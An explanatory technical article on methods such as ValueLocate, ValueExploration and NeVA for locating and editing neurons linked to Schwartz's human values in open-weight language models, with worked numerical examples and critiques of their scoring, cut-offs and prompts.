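# Locating and editing value-related neurons in large language models

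## Neurons, human values and the experiments that connect them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its text often favours one human value over another. For example, if a user asks whether a friend should leave a safe job to travel, one answer may stress security and another adventure. Since 2025, several research groups have claimed that a small set of the network's units, called neurons, strongly influences which answer the model gives, and that changing the output of those neurons changes the values the model expresses.

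Three studies make the claim in detail. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, introduced a method called ValueLocate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, introduced another, NeVA. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values a model expresses by default with those it expresses on instruction. All three used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, because the methods need access to numbers inside the network.

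A "value neuron" is a neuron that one of these methods has linked to a value. The neuron may also have other functions. The practical question is whether a method that finds and edits such neurons in one model still works on models with a different design, developer or size.

### Inside a transformer block

The models in these studies are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks with the same layout. For every token the network maintains a vector, that is, a list of numbers, which passes up through the stack. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. No block overwrites it; each block adds two vectors to it, as Su and colleagues write:

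$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the residual stream of token $i$ after block $l$, $A_i^l$ is the output of the block's attention layer and $F_i^l$ the output of its feed-forward layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

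A neuron is one intermediate unit of a feed-forward layer. It has input weights, an activation and an output weight vector. The network multiplies the incoming vector by the input weights, passes the result through a fixed non-linear function, and so obtains the activation, a single number. It then multiplies the output weight vector by that number. The layer's output is the sum of these products over all its neurons (leaving out constant terms):

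$$F(x) = \sum_{k} a_k\, o_k, \qquad a_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot x)$$

In this formula $x$ is the vector that enters the layer, $w_k$ the input weights of neuron $k$, $a_k$ its activation, $o_k$ its output weight vector and $\sigma$ the non-linear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, $w_k$ and $o_k$ are fixed, and only $a_k$ varies from token to token. A neuron can therefore change the residual stream only along the line of $o_k$, and $a_k$ sets how far. All three value studies write the layer in this form, although Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have gated layers, in which $a_k$ is a product of two terms. The output of a gated layer is still a sum over neurons, but the formula for $a_k$ is different.

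Small numbers make the sum concrete. Take a residual stream of two numbers and a layer of two neurons, and ignore normalisation. Let $x$ = (1, 2). Neuron 1 has input weights (1, 0.5) and output weight vector (0.5, 0). Neuron 2 has input weights (−1, 1) and output weight vector (−1, 2). With ReLU, the activations are:

- neuron 1: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2
- neuron 2: −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1

The layer's output is 2 × (0.5, 0) + 1 × (−1, 2) = (0, 2), and the residual stream becomes (1, 2) + (0, 2) = (1, 4).

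Suppose the first coordinate tracks how strongly the text expresses security. To increase it, an experimenter can double the activation of neuron 1, from 2 to 4. The layer's output is then (1, 2) and the stream becomes (2, 4). Setting the activation of neuron 2 to zero also works, giving an output of (1, 0) and a stream of (2, 2). Both edits move the first coordinate from 1 to 2, but silencing neuron 2 also lowers the second coordinate by 2. That coordinate could represent anything, including another value or the grammar of the sentence. The effect of an edit also depends on the token. For a token with $x$ = (−2, 1), the input to neuron 1 is −1.5, so ReLU returns zero and doubling the activation changes nothing. Real layers pose the same problem with many more neurons, 14,336 in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

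### Where the idea of editing neurons came from

Early work on feed-forward neurons studied word patterns and facts rather than values. In 2020 Geva and colleagues proposed viewing the feed-forward layer as a key-value memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and its output weight vector is the value stored under that key. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. These were mostly surface patterns in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The experiments also showed that neurons work in combination. A typical text activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction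 for the next token differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this interpretation to develop a way of editing models. They gave BERT-base, an older model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up how sensitive the probability of the correct answer was to the activation at each step. They kept the neurons that scored high across differently worded prompts for the same fact, about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. A comparison method picked neurons by the size of their activation alone, and zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%. About half of the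 neurons it picked were shared by facts of quite different kinds. Dai and colleagues also rewrote output weight vectors to replace one fact with another. The new fact became the model's top answer in 34% of attempts, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions the interpretation of knowledge neurons, while *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes feed-forward layers in key-value terms. The value studies took their procedure from earlier neuron research. They score neurons, edit the highest-scoring ones and check what changes.

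The term "value vector" has several meanings in this literature. For Geva and colleagues, it is the output weight vector of one neuron and has nothing to do with human values. For Han and colleagues, it is a direction in the residual stream, computed as the average vector over responses that express, say, benevolence, minus the average over responses that do not. "Value direction" is a clearer name for this second meaning. There is one output weight vector per neuron but one value direction per value and layer, so confusing them makes the formulas unreadable. Yang and colleagues use "value vector" in both senses, for output weight vectors in their equations and for value directions in a table of associated words. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a survey of 106 models, uses the term for a list of ten scores that summarises a model's answers to a questionnaire.

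### Schwartz's ten values

The human values in these experiments come from psychology. Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed in 1992 that people in all cultures recognise ten basic values, and he told them apart by the goal behind each. The goal behind stimulation, for example, is excitement, novelty and challenge. Su and colleagues list the ten under four higher-order dimensions:

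| Higher-order dimension | Basic values | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Freedom, creativity, a varied life, pleasure |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Social order, obedience, humility |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, hedonism | Success, ambition, authority, wealth |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Equality, protecting the environment, honesty, loyalty |

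Hedonism appears twice because it sits on the border between two dimensions. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) describes conflicts between particular values, such as power against universalism or tradition against hedonism, as near-universal. According to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), findings from 82 countries support the theory across cultures. This evidence is about people and doesn't show whether a network trained on their text has the same structure inside.

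In an article refining the theory, Schwartz (2012) noted that the vast majority of earlier studies had used either the ten values or the four dimensions. Research on language models is split the same way. Su and colleagues locate neurons for the four dimensions, while Yang and colleagues and Han and colleagues locate neurons for the ten values, so a neuron for "conservation" in one study is not directly comparable with a neuron for "security" in another.

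Opposed values are useful for finding value-related neurons because they make it easier to construct matched texts. A neuron that activates strongly whenever the model writes about security may not be specific to security, since it may activate just as strongly on any advice, or on any English text. The baseline method that Dai and colleagues used for comparison failed in much the same way. Isolating a value requires two sets of texts that share topic, length and format but differ in the value, so that subtracting one set's activations from the other's cancels what they share. Opposed values provide such pairs, because the same dilemma (keep the steady job or go travelling) has one answer that favours security and another that favours stimulation. The circle also provides a way to check an edit, since raising security ought to lower stimulation and may well raise conformity, its neighbour.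 If every value rises at once, the edit has probably changed something more general than security.

To locate neurons, Su and colleagues contrast a value with a reversed description of the same value, Yang and colleagues use pairs of texts of which only one expresses the value, and Han and colleagues sort a model's own responses by whether they express it. None of the three studies contrasts a value with the opposite one on Schwartz's circle. Rejecting conservation is not quite the same as endorsing openness to change, so these experiments have drawn on Schwartz's theory more for categories and expectations than for the contrast itself.

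### The five steps of an experiment

Although the studies differ, in each one the researchers elicit a value, score the neurons, select some of them, edit those, and then measure what the model writes. Every step involves a choice that the researchers made while working with particular models.

Eliciting a value means getting the model to process text that expresses it. Su and colleagues told the model to adopt a described outlook and then answer a question about an everyday situation. Han and colleagues collected responses to 26,334 real user queries, both with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. Yang and colleagues used 100 pairs of texts per value from an earlier study. Prompts may not carry over well between models, because an instruction to adopt an outlook works only as well as the model follows instructions, and a model with half a billion parameters may follow them less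 faithfully than one with nine billion. Han and colleagues also found that the value directions for instructed and uninstructed responses overlap only in part, so eliciting the same value in a different way can lead to partly different neurons.

Each neuron then receives a score for its link to the value. ValueLocate compares how often the neuron's activation is above zero under the value and under its reversal. NeVA compares the neuron's output weight vector with a value direction, which comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream. The score may not mean the same thing in another model, because a cut-off at zero suits some activation functions better than others, and a value direction is specific to the model and layer in which it was measured.

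The two studies use different kinds of cut-off to select neurons from their scores. Su and colleagues keep neurons whose activation frequency differs by more than 3 percentage points between the two conditions, a threshold they chose from tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues usually keep the top 3% of neurons in the layers they edit. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, that would be about 430, whereas Su and colleagues report that fewer than 0.4% of neurons are value-related, which would be fewer than 60 per layer. The size of the "small set" depends heavily on the cut-off. Yang and colleagues also set the range of layers separately for each model: layers 11 to 26 in Llama-3-8B, 9 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 to 30 in Llama-2-13B. In Llama-2-13B, they raised the share of neurons to 4% for power, security and tradition.

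The edit changes the activations of the selected neurons while the model runs. In NeVA, researchers choose the size of the change by setting a strength parameter. When Yang and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 1.0 for the value "achievement", the share of answers that favoured achievement rose from 36% to 61%. They settled on a strength of 0.9 for nine of the ten values in Llama-3-8B, but 1.0 for eight of the ten in Llama-2-13B. It is mildly encouraging that such modest adjustments were enough, but the researchers still had to tune the edit again for each model.

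All three groups use another language model to judge the results, and Han and colleagues add a standard psychological questionnaire. The judges' scores may not be comparable across models. In the NeVA experiments, the judge answers yes or no to whether a response favours the target value, and it must answer "no" if the response weighs pros and cons. When asked whether David should help a friend move house and miss a weekend away, the model edited with NeVA for benevolence began its answer with "Of course!", while other methods produced lists of considerations. A model that usually gives balanced advice starts with a low score under this rule (the unedited model scored 6% for achievement), and a model that gives blunt advice may start much higher. Two models with the same score after editing may therefore have changed by different amounts.

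Su and colleagues tested ValueLocate on four models, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They list as a limitation that the method may need adaptations for other architectures, but they do not specify what those adaptations would be.

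## Finding value neurons by comparing activations

The most direct way to score neurons is to compare their activations on text that expresses a value with their activations on text that does not. In ValueLocate, Su and colleagues compare activations for a value and its reversal. In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a method they call ValueExploration to make the comparison for twelve values at once.

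The baseline in Dai and colleagues' experiments showed that high activation alone is poor evidence of what a neuron does. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, found the same in a larger model, Llama-2-7B. They changed the neurons that a question activated most strongly, then compared the effect on that question with the effect on unrelated ones. For questions on school subjects, the two effects were the same size. With neurons chosen by their own method, boosting had 4.4 times as large an effect on the target question as on unrelated ones, and suppression had 5.6 times as large an effect.

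### ValueLocate: a value against its reversal

Su and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, ValueInsight, mostly by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o. It contains 640 value descriptions and 15,000 situational questions. Each description presents a person's outlook in at least 50 words and addresses that person as "you". Each of Schwartz's four higher-order dimensions has 80 descriptions of someone who holds the value and 80 of someone who holds the reverse. Su and colleagues told GPT-4o to leave out the value's name and key words, so a description of conservation should not contain "obedience". Each question describes an everyday dilemma in at least 100 words, on a topic such as family or the arts, and asks what the respondent thinks or would do.

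To locate neurons, Su and colleagues join a description to a question. They ask the model to forget who it is, immerse itself in the value, adopt its tone and attitude as well as its perspective, and answer in under 300 words. They then score each neuron in four steps:

1. Add up the neuron's activation over all $T$ tokens of the input: $m_k = \sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{k,i}$.
2. Over all prompts that describe the value, find the share $p^+$ for which this sum is above zero.
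3. Find the same share, $p^-$, over the prompts that describe the reverse.
4. Subtract: $\delta = p^+ - p^-$.

A neuron with $\delta$ above 3 percentage points counts as supporting the value, and one below −3 points as opposing it.

Suppose a neuron's sum is positive on 620 of 1,000 prompts that describe conservation and on 570 of 1,000 that describe its reverse. Then $\delta$ = 0.62 − 0.57 = 0.05, and the neuron counts as supporting conservation. A neuron that responds to any English text might have a positive sum on 995 prompts in one condition and 993 in the other. Its $\delta$ would be 0.002, so it does not count as a value neuron.

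The score does not reflect how strongly a neuron responds. If a neuron's sum were 40 on every conservation prompt and 2 on every reversed prompt, $\delta$ would be zero and ValueLocate would miss it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection in research on languages, where a neuron can be active equally often in two languages while its activations fall in clearly separate ranges. The paper therefore compares the full distributions of activations and measures how far they overlap.

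Summing before checking the sign also affects the result. With ReLU, one active token in a long prompt would make the sum positive, so most neurons would probably have shares near 100% in both conditions. The models in this research use activation functions that can return small negative numbers, so the sum can be positive or negative.

ValueLocate closely resembles an earlier method for personality traits. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, also paired situational questions with descriptions of opposite poles, such as extroverted and introverted, and subtracted one activation share from the other. However, they counted tokens instead of prompts, included only tokens the model generated, and used a stricter cut-off of 10 points. They still selected around 20,000 neurons in Llama-3-8B, about 4% of the 458,752 in its feed-forward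 layers. Su and colleagues selected under 0.4% of the neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions, so their total would be below about 1,850. Personality traits are not values, but this tenfold gap suggests that the way of counting strongly affects how sparse value neurons appear.

### Where the 3% cut-off comes from

Su and colleagues chose the cut-off from the results of editing. On Llama-3.1-8B, they edited the neurons selected by each of a range of cut-offs and had GPT-4o rate the clarity and grammar of the answers from 1 to 5. A lower cut-off selects more neurons, which raises the value score but damages the text. They chose 3 points, where text quality had levelled off and the value score was still fairly high. This cut-off is a compromise for one model at one editing strength, and there is no reason to expect a natural boundary between value neurons and the rest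 there.

Some neurons could also pass the cut-off by chance. ValueInsight has an average of 3,750 questions per dimension. If Su and colleagues used that many independent prompts in each condition, a neuron with a 50% chance of activating on any prompt in both conditions would still show a gap of more than 3 percentage points, in either direction, about 1% of the time, which is more than the share of neurons they selected. The rate is far lower for neurons that are almost always or almost never active, and reusing the same questions in both conditions would lower it further, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set. Repeating the procedure with the descriptions shuffled between the two conditions would show how many neurons pass by chance.

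For all four dimensions, the selected neurons lay mostly in the middle of the network, around layer 15 of 32. This is equally consistent with the model processing values at a shared stage and with the method finding neurons for something all the prompts have in common, such as taking on a character.

### The result on Llama-3.1-8B

For comparison, Su and colleagues used three other methods of finding neurons, none of which was designed for values:

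- **LPIP** (Log Probability and Inner Products) ranks neurons by how much each one increases the log probability of the model's prediction.
- **QRNCA** (Query-Relevant Neuron Cluster Attribution), the method of Chen and colleagues, turns an open question into a multiple-choice one and measures how sensitive the probability of the correct option is to each neuron. It gives less weight to neurons that score high on many different questions.
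- **CGVST** (Causal Gradient Variation with Special Tokens) picks neurons by how gradients, a measure of sensitivity, vary at a few pivotal tokens such as separators in the prompt.

Su and colleagues used the neurons each method found to edit the model, once to strengthen a value and once to weaken it. A judge model then scored the answers to 100 questions per dimension from 1 to 5, where 5 means the value is strongly present. The scores below are averages over ten runs of the judge, with the score after strengthening first and the score after weakening second.

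| Method | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIP | 4.20 / 2.40 | 4.30 / 2.50 | 3.65 / 2.05 | 3.82 / 1.42 |
| QRNCA | 4.35 / 2.55 | 4.15 / 2.60 | 3.72 / 2.15 | 3.75 / 1.35 |
| CGVST | 4.42 / 2.35 | 4.25 / 2.55 | 3.85 / 2.00 | 3.88 / 1.30 |
| ValueLocate | 4.68 / 2.21 | 4.60 / 2.30 | 4.15 / 1.86 | 4.08 / 1.20 |

ValueLocate has the highest score after strengthening and the lowest after weakening in every column. It also scored highest in all four dimensions when Su and colleagues tested the strengthened model on two existing sets of value items. The tables allow the methods to be compared with each other, but they don't show how much each method changed the model's scores because they omit the unedited model.

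The distance between the two scores in a cell is a rough substitute. For openness to change, it is 2.47 points with ValueLocate and 2.07 with CGVST. Across the four dimensions, the best baseline's distance is between 78% and 90% of ValueLocate's, so methods built for facts and tasks found neurons that produced most of ValueLocate's effect on the value scores. When Su and colleagues edited between 10 and 50 neurons per dimension, the score rose steadily with neurons from ValueLocate but barely changed with randomly chosen ones. The choice of neurons clearly matters, but the contrast between opposite poles seems to contribute only a modest part of the effect.

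This estimate calls for caution because scores near 5 leave little room for a better method to show its advantage. The edit also boosts one group of neurons and suppresses another, and Su and colleagues do not explain how they divided the baselines' neurons into these two groups.

### ValueExploration: selectivity among twelve values

ValueExploration contrasts each value with other values rather than with its own reversal. Hu and colleagues studied twelve Chinese social values: prosperity, democracy, justice, rule of law, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce C-Voice, a dataset in English and Chinese. It has 6,000 examples per value for locating neurons (72,000 in all) and another 200 per value for testing.

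Each example is a short dilemma told as a first-person story, with one choice that upholds the value and one that violates it. For dedication, one of the underlying conflicts is between personal interests and social responsibilities. The examples for locating neurons also include a rationale explaining why the choice that upholds the value is the right one.

Hu and colleagues do not ask the model to play a role or to write anything. They feed it the finished text and record, for each neuron and each value $v$, the share $p_v$ of tokens on which the activation is above zero. They then divide the twelve shares by their total, so that they add up to one, and compute the entropy:

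$$H = -\sum_{v=1}^{12} \hat{p}_v \ln \hat{p}_v, \qquad \hat{p}_v = \frac{p_v}{\sum_u p_u}$$

Entropy is low when a neuron's activity is concentrated on a few values and high when it is spread evenly. The score is adapted from LAPE (Language Activation Probability Entropy), which measures how selectively a neuron responds to different languages (*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, 2026).

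If a neuron is active on 12% of tokens for dedication and on 1% for each of the eleven other values, these rates add up to 23%. Dividing each rate by this total gives a $\hat{p}$ of 12/23 = 0.522 for dedication and 1/23 = 0.043 for each of the others. The entropy is 0.522 × 0.651 + 11 × 0.043 × 3.135, or about 1.84. A neuron that is equally active for all twelve values has the highest possible entropy, ln 12, or about 2.48.

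Hu and colleagues keep the 1.5% of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text and 2% for Chinese. In Llama-3-8B, 1.5% is about 6,900 neurons. They then assign a neuron to every value for which its activation frequency exceeds another threshold, so one neuron can belong to several values. A fixed percentage is easy to apply to a model of another size, but it keeps the same share of neurons even if none of them are selective for a value, whereas ValueLocate's cut-off could in principle keep none.

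Hu and colleagues rated each set of neurons by how many values responded to their own neurons and how strongly. As they enlarged the dataset, the rating first fell and then rose, with larger swings in Chinese than in English.

### What each score picks out

The table uses hypothetical neurons to show how a subtraction differs from an entropy score. The gap, in percentage points, is a neuron's activation frequency for the favoured value minus its frequency for any value outside the favoured group.

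| Activation frequency | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 12% for one value, 1% for the eleven others | 11 | 1.84 |
| 1.2% for one value, 0.1% for the eleven others | 1.1 | 1.84 |
| 60% for one value, 50% for the eleven others | 10 | 2.48 |
| 12% for two values, 1% for the ten others | 11 | 1.77 |

Entropy depends only on ratios, so a neuron that is almost never active can get the same score as one that is active ten times as often, while a frequently active neuron with a gap of 10 points appears unselective. A subtraction rule with a cut-off at 3 points would keep the frequently active neuron and drop the rarely active one. In the last row, a neuron that responds equally to two values has lower entropy than a neuron that responds to one, so low entropy indicates few values, not necessarily one. Among the neurons that Hu and colleagues located in Mistral-7B, those for justice and rule of law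 overlapped heavily in both languages.

The choice of which descriptions to compare matters more than how the difference in activation is calculated. ValueLocate compares a value with its reversal on questions about the same dimension, which should exclude neurons that respond only to the topic. For example, a neuron that responds to talk about careers will be active whether the character is ambitious or not. But the comparison can still pick up neurons that respond to other differences between the two descriptions, especially a general difference between pleasant and unpleasant people. The reverse of self-transcendence is described as someone unhelpful, dishonest and disloyal, so a neuron for kindness, or just for a positive tone, would pass the test for self-transcendence and possibly for other values too.

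ValueExploration has the opposite problem. A neuron that is active for kind characters in general will be active for most of the twelve values, so it will have high entropy. But every example contains both the choice that upholds the value and the one that violates it, and each value has only two underlying conflicts. A neuron that responds to courts and contracts would therefore be selective for the rule of law, and one that responds to offices and deadlines would be selective for dedication, even if neither is related to the model's preferences.

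Research on cultures suggests a partial remedy. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same entropy score to find neurons for a culture and neurons for the associated language, then removes the language neurons from the culture set. For values, one could use texts that carry no value judgement to find neurons for the topics of the dilemmas, then remove those from the value set. One could also combine the two approaches by measuring the difference between opposite poles for every value and keeping the neurons for which only one difference is large.

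A fair comparison of such alternatives must select the same number of neurons with each. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that process images as well as text, keeping the top 1% of neurons whether it scores them by activation frequency, entropy or difference from the average across cultures. The same kind of comparison on one set of value texts would show how much of the difference between ValueLocate and ValueExploration comes from the score and how much from the data.

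### The trouble with role-play prompts

ValueLocate depends on the model taking on a character when told to. Both conditions use the same instruction, so a neuron's response to the instruction alone should cancel out in the comparison. Responses to the character description remain because the description differs between conditions.

Su and colleagues' scoring formula sums activations over the whole input sequence, including the description. A neuron can therefore score high because it activates while the model reads that "you" cherish order and routine, even if it has no influence on the answer. Leaving out key words helps, but 80 descriptions of the same outlook will still share vocabulary. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only generated tokens. Style can still affect scores based on generated text. Su and colleagues ask the model to copy the character's tone and attitude,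 so a neuron for blunt or solemn phrasing may be mistaken for a value neuron.

Models may also follow some descriptions more closely than others. A model trained to be helpful and honest could play a selfish character less fully than a generous one, so $\delta$ would partly measure how closely the model follows the description. Some evidence supports concerns about prompts. Han and colleagues found that neurons tied only to prompted expression respond more to value definitions and keywords, such as "warning" or "threat" for security, than to situations in which the value is at stake. An easy check would be to keep the description in the prompt but replace the dilemma with an unrelated task, such as adding two numbers. Neurons whose activations still differ between the poles are probably responding to the description.

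Hu and colleagues remove the role-play by feeding the model finished text. Using Llama-3-8B and Chinese text, they compared this with letting the model write its own response. Switching off the neurons located from finished text reduced support for the choices that uphold the values more than switching off those located from the model's own responses. However, the finished text included the rationale, while the model that wrote its own response saw only the story and the choices, so the advantage may come from the rationale rather than from reading. A rationale for patriotism is also likely to use patriotic words, which brings back the problem of keywords. And a neuron may help a model understand an argument for a value without making the model favour that value.

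Both methods also have to run the model over thousands of texts and record every neuron's activation. Yang and colleagues object to the amount of computation this takes. NeVA avoids most of it because output weight vectors are the same for every text, so each neuron needs only one calculation per value once the value direction is known. Some recent studies of values differ from both activation methods. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes moral foundations, a set of basic moral concerns from psychology, as directions in the residual stream composed of finer features.

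## Finding value neurons from their output weights

NeVA starts from what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than how often it is active. If researchers know which direction in the stream corresponds to the value of security, they can compare each neuron's output weight vector with that direction.

In the two-neuron layer described earlier, the first coordinate tracked security, so the value direction is (1, 0). Neuron 1's output weight vector, (0.5, 0), points exactly along that direction, while neuron 2's, (−1, 2), points partly against it. In a real model, researchers don't know the value direction beforehand and have to estimate it from texts.

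### Two estimates of a value direction

Yang and colleagues use a linear probe. They took the approach and the training texts from ConVA, a method that Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, developed for changing a model's values without selecting neurons. The probe takes the residual stream vector $h$ at one layer and returns the probability that the text expresses the value:

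$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $d$ and the constant $b$ until texts that express the value get a probability near 1 and other texts get a probability near 0. The vector $d$ then serves as the value direction.

Han and colleagues subtract one average from another. If $\bar h(r)$ is the average residual stream vector over all the tokens of a response $r$, $R^+$ the set of responses that express the value and $R^-$ the set of those that don't, the difference of means is:

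$$d = \frac{1}{|R^+|}\sum_{r \in R^+} \bar h(r) \; - \; \frac{1}{|R^-|}\sum_{r \in R^-} \bar h(r)$$

The two estimates can differ considerably even on the same texts, because a probe's weights depend on what best separates the two groups, which may not be what differs between them on average. Suppose the stream has two coordinates with equal spread. Texts that express security are higher on the first coordinate by 1 on average, and the two groups have the same average on the second. Within each group, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both reflect how formal the text is. The difference of means is (1, 0). For normally distributed data, the best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second coordinate removes much of the variation that formality causes in the first. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular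 ones and −1 for opposite ones. A neuron with output weights (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0 with the difference of means but −0.62 with the probe's direction. A method that relies on the probe would count this neuron as opposing security, although it only makes the text more formal.

Han and colleagues compared the difference of means with the probe by steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs. They measured the effect with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale starting at "not like me at all". The probes separated the two kinds of response well, with an F1 score of about 0.95, but steered less effectively. With directions from uninstructed responses, the difference of means raised the target value by 2.41 points on Qwen2.5-7B, and the probe raised it by 1.72. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 1.45 and 0.88. They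 used the same multiplier for both directions, so the comparison is fair only if the directions have similar lengths.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues asked three people to judge answers from Llama-2-7B steered with ConVA and with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses a difference of means. The raters judged that 79% to 87% of the ConVA answers favoured the target value, compared with 47% to 52% of the CAA answers. But ConVA also adjusts the steering strength at each token, while CAA keeps it fixed, so ConVA's better result may have little to do with its direction. When Yang and colleagues ran both methods on Llama-3-8B, CAA produced more consistent gains. On balance, the difference of means looks like the safer estimate of the direction, though NeVA relies on the probe.

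### From sentence pairs to neurons in NeVA

The quality of both estimates depends on the texts used to produce them. Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote a value and 100 that resist it. For security, "online", "digital" and "financial" were among the most frequent words in the first set but not in the second. The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A probe trained on sentences like these would partly detect talk about computers and money.

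To control the context, they then had GPT-4o write 100 texts that express the value, 25 in each of four formats (first-person or third-person, sentence or question). For each text, it also wrote a counterpart in which the character acts in the opposite way, with the grammar, sentence structure and setting as similar as possible. The counterpart had to justify the character's behaviour, so that both texts would present the behaviour favourably. The two sets for security now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and the words found in only one set were mostly about the value itself, such as "safe" and "unpredictability". Three people checked 200 of the texts across all ten values and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable. On Llama-2-7B, ConVA worked better with these pairs than with the uncontrolled sentences.

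The resulting directions mostly make sense when converted into words. Jin and colleagues multiplied each direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token, then listed the tokens with the highest scores. In Llama-3-8B, the direction for achievement gave "perseverance" and the one for hedonism gave "indulge". The direction for power gave "politician", but also "however" and a fragment of program code.

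NeVA uses the pairs in four steps:

1. For each value and layer, train a probe on 70% of the data, using the residual stream at the last token of each text.
2. Test it on the remaining 30%, and discard the layer for that value unless accuracy exceeds 95%.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every output weight vector in the layer and the probe's direction: $s_k = \dfrac{o_k \cdot d}{\lVert o_k \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$.
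4. Keep the neurons with the largest $|s_k|$. Those with a positive score count as aligned with the value, and those with a negative score as opposed to it.

In the two-neuron layer, neuron 1 has a score of 1 and neuron 2 has a score of −0.45. Keeping both signs matters because the edit strengthens contributions towards the value and weakens contributions against it.

A probe can pass the accuracy filter even if the model doesn't rely on the probe's direction when it writes an answer. The probe learns from about 140 short texts, while the residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so many directions can separate the training texts perfectly. High accuracy on 60 further texts from the same generator shows only that the chosen direction works for texts of that kind.

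Using only the last token is also risky. Han and colleagues found that directions from the last five tokens of a response steered much less effectively than directions from all of its tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the last-five-token direction for uninstructed responses even lowered the target value by 1.34 points. But the ConVA texts are far shorter than those responses, so their last token may still reflect the whole text.

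Yang and colleagues restrict the search to the middle layers because probes were less accurate in the early layers and intervening in the final ones made the text less fluent. They usually select 3% of the neurons in each layer, which in Llama-3-8B is about 430 per layer and roughly 6,900 across the 16 layers they edit. Su and colleagues selected fewer than 58 per layer with ValueLocate, less than a seventh as many, but the two methods measure different properties and use different cut-offs.

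Selecting a fixed share of neurons, as ValueExploration also does, returns neurons even if none of them is relevant. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. If the output weight vectors of a layer pointed in random directions, the top 3% would still be 430 neurons, and the weakest of them would score only about 0.034. As a control, Yang and colleagues edited an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, and the model behaved much as it did without editing, so alignment with the probe's direction matters. A stricter control would select neurons that align with a meaningless direction, such as one from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

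The effect of the edit grows with the number of neurons, but not in proportion. For achievement on Llama-3-8B, the unedited model favoured the value in 6% of answers. With the strength of the edit held at 0.9, that share rose as follows:

| Share of neurons selected | Answers favouring achievement | Grammatical answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 100% |
| 2% | 47% | 98% |
| 3% | 52% | 98% |
| 4% | 63% | 98% |
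| 5% | 64% | 93% |

The first 1%, or 143 neurons per layer, accounts for nearly half of the total gain. This is consistent with an informative ranking and suggests that many neurons in the 3% set have small individual effects.

Scoring neurons separately for each value can still select the same neurons for different values. Jin and colleagues found that the directions for security and self-direction are similar at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B, although people tend to experience those values as conflicting. A neuron that aligns closely with one direction will usually align with the other too, so scoring by weights could assign it to both values.

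### Values with and without an instruction

Han and colleagues also locate neurons from their output weights, but they estimate two directions for each value. They estimate the intrinsic direction from responses that a model gives without any instruction about values, and the prompted direction from responses it gives when instructed to prioritise the value.

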